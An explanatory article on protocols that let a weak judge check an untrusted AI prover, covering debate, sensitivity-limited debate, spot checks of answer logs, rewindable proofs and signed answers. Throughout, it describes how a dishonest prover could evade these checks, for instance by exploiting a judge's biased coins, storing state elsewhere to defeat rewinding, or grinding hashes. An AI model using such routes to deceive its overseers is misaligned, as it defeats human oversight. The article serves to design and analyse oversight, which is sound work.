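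The figure of 5*n* applies only to circuits with a restricted set of gates. The judge in a debate can check any two-input gate, and the records for circuits that may use all such gates were lower. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives 3.1*n* for 2022 and 3.5*n* for a 2026 preprint by Mishra and Santhanam. The figure of 8*n* ignores rounding. An address has a whole number of bits, so log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 6 queries guarantee only that the circuit has more than 4*n* gates, which would still have beaten 3.5*n*.

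*The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, a preprint OpenAI published on November 24, 2026, went beyond all these records. Its proof contains a lower bound for *element distinctness*, the problem of deciding whether all the items on a list are different. According to Fakti.bg, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that this bound is at least *n*(log *n*)<sup>*a*</sup> gates for some constant *a* > 0, so it grows faster than any fixed multiple of *n*. A separate preprint of December 4 states a bound of this kind as a result in its own right. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Zamir thinks the bound may be more important than the theorem about matrices.

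The proof of that theorem uses the bound to reach a contradiction. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, explains that the proof begins with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbouring items. A faster way to multiply matrices would make it possible to compress many such networks into one smaller than the element distinctness bound allows. The matrix result covers circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes that nobody has proved it for circuits of logic gates, so it does not affect the number of bits a judge reads.

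Because of the element distinctness bound, proving that some problem needs log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 6 queries would no longer set a record for circuits. A new record would take more than log<sub>2</sub> *n* + *a* log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 3 queries. This threshold exceeds log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 6 once (log<sub>2</sub> *n*)<sup>*a*</sup> passes 8. If *a* is 1, that happens for inputs longer than 256 bits, but if *a* is 0.1, it happens only when log<sub>2</sub> *n* is above a billion.

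A problem can need large circuits and still have a debate with few queries, so the new bound does not mean that a judge has to read more. Element distinctness is an example. Suppose the prover claims that some number appears twice in a list of 32,768 numbers of 32 bits each, which is *n* = 2<sup>20</sup> bits in total. The prover first names the two places where the number appears. A circuit that looks up those two places and compares the numbers needs about 6*n* gates, or 6.3 million, since it does not have to search. The prover writes out the values of these gates and the refuter points to one. The judge reads 23 bits for the gate's address and 3 bits to check the gate, 26 in all. The same method works with at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 6 queries for longer lists of this kind, although circuits that solve the problem without a prover's help must grow faster than *n*.

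### When the refuter cannot find the error

All these counts assume that the refuter can find the wrong gate. It can do this for a circuit by repeating the computation, but it may be unable to find the wrong subclaim in a long argument made of human judgments. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a debate in which the refuter chooses at random where to look, and the prover may use only arguments that a few wrong subclaims cannot overturn.

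They measure how fragile a step is by its *fractional block sensitivity*. Suppose the prover has answered *q* subclaims, and an agreed rule derives the main answer from these answers. A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing all its answers would change the main answer. Each subclaim *i* gets a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight.

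In their example, the main claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it. If the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim, at least 17 of those answers would have to be wrong to change the majority. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers is enough, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, one wrong answer changes the majority and the sensitivity is 50. If a claim needs all 99 subclaims to be true, the sensitivity is 99. The measure is equivalent to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires.

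The debate has *d* levels and a sensitivity limit ρ:

1. The prover answers the main question, divides it into subclaims and answers each of them. It loses if these answers do not lead to its main answer.
2. The refuter computes the sensitivity of this step. If it is above ρ, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise the refuter picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
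4. After *d* levels, a person answers the question that remains. The prover wins if it gave the same answer.

An honest prover always wins if it can find an argument within the limit and answer its subclaims correctly. If the prover's main answer is false, the subclaims it answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the main answer. This block has weight at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so the refuter picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over *d* levels, the refuter catches the prover with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

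With ρ = 4 and five levels, the chance of catching a false answer is 1 in 1,024 per debate. Catching one with 99 percent probability takes 4,714 debates, and people have to answer one question in each. Checking every paper at every level would take about 9.5 billion answers. Li and colleagues need order ρ<sup>*d*</sup> log *n* debates to reduce the error to an inverse polynomial in *n*.

Their guarantee is that honest play is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. This is stronger than the guarantee of prover-estimator debate, which limits dishonesty only on average over many questions and needs an estimator that adapts to the prover's strategy.

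Li and colleagues also proved that no other method that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can do much better on the same argument. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a judge and an honest refuter together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>*d*</sup> human answers to decide with error at most ε. In the example with ρ = 4, the minimum for an error of 1 percent is 1,004 answers, compared with the protocol's 4,714. They proved this by finding a set of answers that the judge and refuter would probably never ask about, but that would reverse the conclusion if changed. The bound applies only when all the questions at the lowest level are different.

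The bound also counts the human answers that the refuter needs, so it is consistent with debates that a judge can settle with one human answer. A refuter can go straight to a false answer if it already knows what people would say about every paper, but otherwise it has to ask them first.

The refuter now needs many coins, though the judge still tosses none. In the example, 11 coins per level are enough to choose among the papers and keep the chance of picking a false answer at 1/4 or more. Five levels take 55 coins, so 4,714 debates take 259,270. If the number of levels grows as log *n*, the number of coins grows as a power of *n*. The refuter therefore keeps the number of coins small only if it can locate the error.

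The coins can be public, as long as the prover answers all the subclaims at a level before it sees which one the refuter picks. The weights depend only on the prover's answers and the agreed rule, not on which subclaims are false, so a trusted program could compute them and toss the coins in place of a refuter that might secretly be working for the prover.

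## Oversight without an honest opponent, 2026

A judge that can trust neither debater has to look for false answers itself, so it needs random bits again. In 2026, two teams designed protocols in which a judge faces a single untrusted prover and asks people only a few questions. The protocols work if a small share of false answers cannot change the result. If a single false answer can change it, the judge has to check most of the answers, however many random bits it uses.

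### When one answer can decide the result

Suppose an AI system asks an oracle, such as a human expert, a million yes-or-no questions and truthfully claims that the number of yes answers is odd. The judge asks the oracle some of these questions, and an honest prover convinces it that the claim is true. If the oracle's answer to question 700,000 had been different, the claim would be false, but a dishonest prover could still send the judge the same messages. Unless the judge asked question 700,000, it would see the same messages and answers as before and accept the false claim.

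To accept the false claim at most a third of the time, the judge must ask that question with probability at least 2/3. The same argument applies to each of the other questions, so the judge must ask about 667,000 questions on average.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves a limit of this kind for an oracle that gives random answers. For some computations of *t* steps, the judge has to ask on the order of *t* questions, about as many as it would need to do the computation alone. The limit holds even if dishonest provers have limited computing power.

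Barbara and colleagues also showed that the prover cannot always shorten its evidence. Their example is a table with 2<sup>*t*</sup> rows of *t* random bits, and the claim that some row contains only zeros. The prover can name the row in *t* bits. If its message is much shorter, the judge cannot tell which row to read and would probably reach the same verdict whether or not that row was all zeros.

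A debate works despite the limit on questions because the refuter names a false answer and the judge asks the oracle only about that answer. With a single prover, there is no refuter to name a false answer, so the claims have to be easier to check.

### Results that survive some false answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, restrict the claims to robust computations. A computation is ε-*robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are false. For example, a program asks 1,000 readers whether a contract is misleading and outputs yes if more than half say yes. If 640 say yes, a prover can falsify up to 139 answers without changing the output, so ε is 0.139.

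A false answer may also change which questions the program asks next. The definition counts an answer as false only if it is wrong for the question the program actually asked. Suppose the first answer decides which of two experts answers the other 999 questions, and the experts disagree. One false answer can then reverse the result even though the other 999 are true. This computation is therefore not robust.

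If the prover's result is false but follows from the answers in its log, more than a fraction ε of those answers must be false, so the prover can no longer cheat by changing a single human answer.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless readers, but it may not reduce the judge's work. Suppose a claim is true only if the answers to 1,000 questions are all yes, and 101 people answer each question. A prover can reverse the result by falsifying 51 of the 101,000 answers, so ε is about 0.0005. The judge would need about 2,200 samples to catch this prover two times out of three, but it could instead ask each of the 1,000 questions once. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

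### What a spot check costs

Suppose the log contains *q* answers and more than a fraction ε of them are false. A judge that picks *t* answers independently at random misses all the false ones with probability at most

(1 − ε)<sup>*t*</sup>

Each sample takes log<sub>2</sub> *q* coin flips, so *t* samples take *t* × log<sub>2</sub> *q*. For ε = 0.1 and a log of 2<sup>26</sup> answers (about 67 million), 11 samples reduce the error below 1/3 and use 286 coin flips. Reducing the error to 2<sup>−40</sup>, less than one in a trillion, takes 264 samples and 6,864 coin flips.

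The judge can use fewer random bits by choosing its samples with a walk on an expander graph, as in repeated checks of a written certificate. The table assumes each node has 64 neighbours, so each step takes six random bits.

| How the judge picks answers | Length of log | Error 1/3 | Error 2<sup>−40</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2<sup>26</sup> answers | 11 samples, 286 coins | 264 samples, 6,864 coins |
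| Independently | 2<sup>36</sup> answers | 11 samples, 396 coins | 264 samples, 9,504 coins |
| Expander walk | 2<sup>26</sup> answers | 14 samples, 104 coins | 356 samples, 2,156 coins |
| Expander walk | 2<sup>36</sup> answers | 14 samples, 114 coins | 356 samples, 2,166 coins |

The number of samples depends only on ε and the error, so a longer log adds random bits to each independent pick but doesn't require more picks. With an expander walk, a longer log adds bits only to the first pick, so a log a thousand times longer takes just ten more bits. But for an error of 2<sup>−40</sup>, the walk needs 92 more samples than independent picks, which makes it a poor choice if a person has to answer each one.

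If the judge picks answers using its coins alone, the coverage bound means it needs more coins as the log gets longer. To sample 11 of 67 million answers, it needs at least 23 coins. If ε shrinks as the log gets longer, the number of samples grows too.

The spot check can also reject an honest prover. In these protocols, the prover can ask the oracle every question, but an AI system that needs 67 million human judgments would have to predict most of them. If 1 percent of its predictions are wrong, the judge will reject a correct result 93 percent of the time, because 264 samples will include at least one wrong prediction. The judge could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more samples to keep the same error probability.

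### Proofs from a single prover

Besides sampling the answers, the judge must check that the result follows from the recorded answers and that the recorded questions are the ones the computation generates.

In the simplest protocol by Chen and colleagues, no question depends on an earlier answer. The judge and the prover proceed as follows:

1. They hold a conversation about the complete list of questions and answers, which the prover does not send. At the end, the judge knows which few entries it needs to see. This tool, an *interactive proof of proximity*, rejects a list with high probability if it differs in many places from every list that would support the claim.
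2. The prover sends those entries, and the judge puts their questions to the oracle to check the answers.
3. The prover shows, in an ordinary interactive proof, that the computation really asks these questions. The oracle plays no part in this step.

If every check passes, the entries the judge saw almost certainly agree with the true list. If the claim is false, robustness guarantees that the true list is far from every list that supports the claim, so the judge probably rejects it.

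This is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. The judge then needs a separate proof for each level of questions, and a dishonest prover could use slightly different lists in different proofs. To prevent this, the prover first sends a checksum of each level. Two different lists that are both close to the same list always have different checksums, so the prover cannot switch between them.

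In another protocol, the prover commits to the whole list by sending a short hash of it. The hash function is *collision-resistant*, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The prover also proves that the hashed list supports the claim. The judge then asks to see 2/ε random entries. For ε = 0.1 and 2<sup>26</sup> answers, the judge needs 520 coins to choose 20 entries.

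The last protocol needs an oracle that is a low-degree polynomial, such as a suitably encoded database, but it does not require robustness. The prover commits to two polynomials, one encoding all the questions and the other all the answers. The judge picks a random point and uses the oracle to check whether the two polynomials match there. With 2<sup>26</sup> questions, an oracle of degree 1,024 and a 128-bit field, this takes 128 random bits and misses a mismatch with probability at most 1 in 2<sup>92</sup>. As in sum-check, a person cannot answer a query at a random point.

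The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The computation involves ℓ questions in *d* levels, its input has *n* bits, and its circuit has depth *D*.

| Protocol by Chen and colleagues | Questions the judge asks | Judge's time | Rounds | Provers it is secure against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | 1/ε | εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n* | *D* | All |
| Robust, dependent questions | *d*/ε | *d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | *dD* | All |
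| Robust, with a hash function | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | Constant | Those with limited computing power |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | *n* | Logarithmic | Those with limited computing power |

The first two protocols need far fewer human answers but may save little computing time. With 2<sup>26</sup> questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 0.1, the term εℓ*D* is 671 million. A computation that tolerates 10 percent false answers also tolerates 0.1 percent, so the judge can run the protocol with ε = 0.001. This reduces the term to 6.7 million but raises the number of questions from the order of ten to the order of a thousand.

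All four protocols require the judge to have a description of the computation, even though the judge is too weak to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check an AI system on a task that nobody knows how to describe step by step. This gap is serious because people want oversight for many such tasks.

### Restoring the prover to a saved state

The judge in an AI oversight protocol often controls the machine that runs the prover. Guan and colleagues use this control in *rewindable* proofs, where the judge saves the prover's state and later restores it.

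This works like cross-examination, except that the judge asks the questions and needs no second debater. The prover computes a long encoded log but does not send it. The judge saves the prover's state at that point and restores it before each question about the log, so no answer can depend on an earlier question.

Questioning two provers that cannot communicate has a similar effect but is less efficient. Rewinding does not increase the error, while the standard conversion to two provers divides the chance of rejecting a false claim by the number of questions. If a rewindable proof asks 100 questions and has an error of 1/3, the two-prover version accepts a false claim up to 99.3 percent of the time in a single run.

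The protocol for robust computations has four steps:

1. The prover carries out the computation and encodes the log, including all the oracle's answers.
2. The judge uses sum-check and a few reads of the encoded log to test whether it is close to the encoding of a valid log that leads to the claimed output.
3. The judge picks (ln 6)/ε of the oracle's answers at random and recovers them, with their questions, from the encoded log.
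4. The judge puts these questions to the oracle and accepts if every answer matches.

Steps 2 and 3 each contribute at most 1/12 to the error, and the chance of missing all the false answers is at most 1/6, so the total error is at most 1/3. For ε = 0.1 and 2<sup>26</sup> answers, the judge uses 468 random bits to sample 18 answers.

The judge's time is roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε. It does not grow with the circuit's depth, unlike in the first two protocols by Chen and colleagues. The honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation. For most circuits, the judge must first read the whole circuit, but it can reuse that work for every later input.

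The protocol needs no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage now that AI systems are testing old cryptographic assumptions, and they cite an October 2026 preprint with a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. They assume instead that restoring the prover's saved state erases everything it has learned since that state was saved. If the prover can store information on another machine and read it after the restore, it can link the judge's questions and the guarantee fails.

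### Tests on handwritten digits and hash functions

Guan and colleagues tested how many resources their protocol uses with an image classifier that, like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment, sees only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier served as the oracle, which took six pixels and a digit and reported whether it would predict that digit. Each computation queried the oracle in this way for many random sets of six pixels from one image and output the majority answer.

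They used 50 images and between 2<sup>8</sup> and 2<sup>26</sup> oracle answers per computation. The median ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32, so at every size the judge needed a median of about 76 questions for an error of 2<sup>−40</sup>. At the largest size the median was 80, about 840,000 times fewer than the 2<sup>26</sup> oracle answers used in the computation.

| Oracle answers in the computation | Judge's questions (median) | Time to do the computation directly | Judge's time |
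|---|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>8</sup> | 76 | 0.06 microseconds | 0.45 milliseconds |
| 2<sup>22</sup> | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.1 milliseconds |
| 2<sup>26</sup> | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 1.9 milliseconds |

The judge became faster than direct computation once the computation needed about seven million answers. The researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each one took only a table lookup. With people or a large model as the oracle, the judge would save time on much smaller computations. The prover took about 0.9 seconds at the largest size, roughly 60 times as long as direct computation.

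These results show that the protocol can run with few resources, but the task did not need a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many sets of pixels on its own. They also chose only images for which ε was at least 1/8 at the smallest size. A harder test would use computations that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier answers.

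A second experiment, which had no oracle, compared rewinding with Flock, a 2026 proof system that checks large batches of hash computations. Flock's prover commits to its evidence with a hash function. Guan and colleagues kept Flock's underlying checks but replaced the commitment with rewinding, which made the prover about twice as fast. For the largest batch, the prover's time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

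Part of this gain comes from a lower security level. Flock's prover computes the judge's random choices from a hash of its own messages, so a dishonest prover can privately try one message after another until it gets favourable choices. With an error of 2<sup>−40</sup>, about a trillion tries would be enough on average, so Flock aims for 128 bits of security. A rewound prover gets one attempt while the judge watches, so 40 bits are enough. The rewound prover also saves time by not hashing its evidence and by finishing the encoding only for the parts the judge asks to see.

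### The protocol's other coins

Guan and colleagues do not count the random bits the judge uses, but one can estimate the number for the largest digit experiment. The judge reads 64 whole columns of a table that holds the encoded log. The estimate assumes a log of 2<sup>30</sup> bits, a table with 2<sup>16</sup> columns, and 128-bit random numbers, as in the comparison with Flock.

| What the judge chooses at random | Calculation | Coins |
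|---|---|---|
| 80 of the 2<sup>26</sup> oracle answers | 80 × 26 | 2,080 |
| 64 columns of the table | 64 × 16 | 1,024 |
| One number per round in a sum-check of 30 rounds | 30 × 128 | 3,840 |
| Weights for checking the 80 recovered answers together | 80 × 128 | 10,240 |

The total is about 17,000 coins, plus 3,840 for each further sum-check. Picking the oracle answers takes about an eighth of the total. The judge could avoid most of the coins in the last item by drawing one random number, which takes 128 coins, and using its powers as the weights. This raises the chance of missing a wrong answer at that step to at most 80 in 2<sup>128</sup>.

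If ε and the error are fixed, the number of coins in the general protocol grows as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size. Sum-check, for example, has a logarithmic number of rounds and uses a logarithmic number of coins in each. In principle, the judge could instead use rewinding to read a probabilistically checkable proof. This would reduce the total to logarithmic order but require far more work from the prover.

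### Signed answers in place of robustness

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes another way to manage without an honest opponent, in which the oracle digitally signs each answer together with its question. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. A doctor could sign medical judgments, a laboratory its test results, and trusted hardware the answers of a database.

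The prover then shows that it has a log that supports its claim and contains only valid signatures. Checking such a log is an ordinary computation without an oracle, so the judge can use existing proof systems and does not have to query the oracle. To support a false claim, the prover would have to forge a signature. The computation does not have to be robust, but the judge has to trust the signer, and the guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power.

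The proof can also keep the log secret, for example if it contains medical records. Chiesa and colleagues proved that secrecy is impossible for some computations without signatures, even in a debate, because the judge may have to ask a question that reveals the secret.

Signatures reduce the judge's work but not the oracle's. If a claim depends on a million human judgments, people have to make and sign all of them, and the prover cannot substitute its own predictions for any of them.

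### Where the coins come from

All these error estimates assume that the prover cannot predict the judge's random bits. If the judge is a language model, a separate program should supply them, since the model's own "random" choices may follow a pattern that the prover has learned. Suppose the judge picks each answer in one half of the log only a fifth as often as it should. The prover can exploit this bias by putting all its false answers in that half. If 10 percent of the answers are false, each sample finds one with probability 2 percent instead of 10, and the judge needs 55 samples instead of 11 to bring the error below 1/3.

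Systems like Flock compute the random choices with a hash function, so they don't need a separate source of randomness. Barbara and colleagues note in their slides that this method is sometimes insecure in practice, even for protocols that would be secure with a truly random function.

If the judge's random number generator runs on the same machine as the prover, rewinding the prover to a saved state also restores the generator. The judge then gets the same coins again, so repeating the check does not reduce the error.
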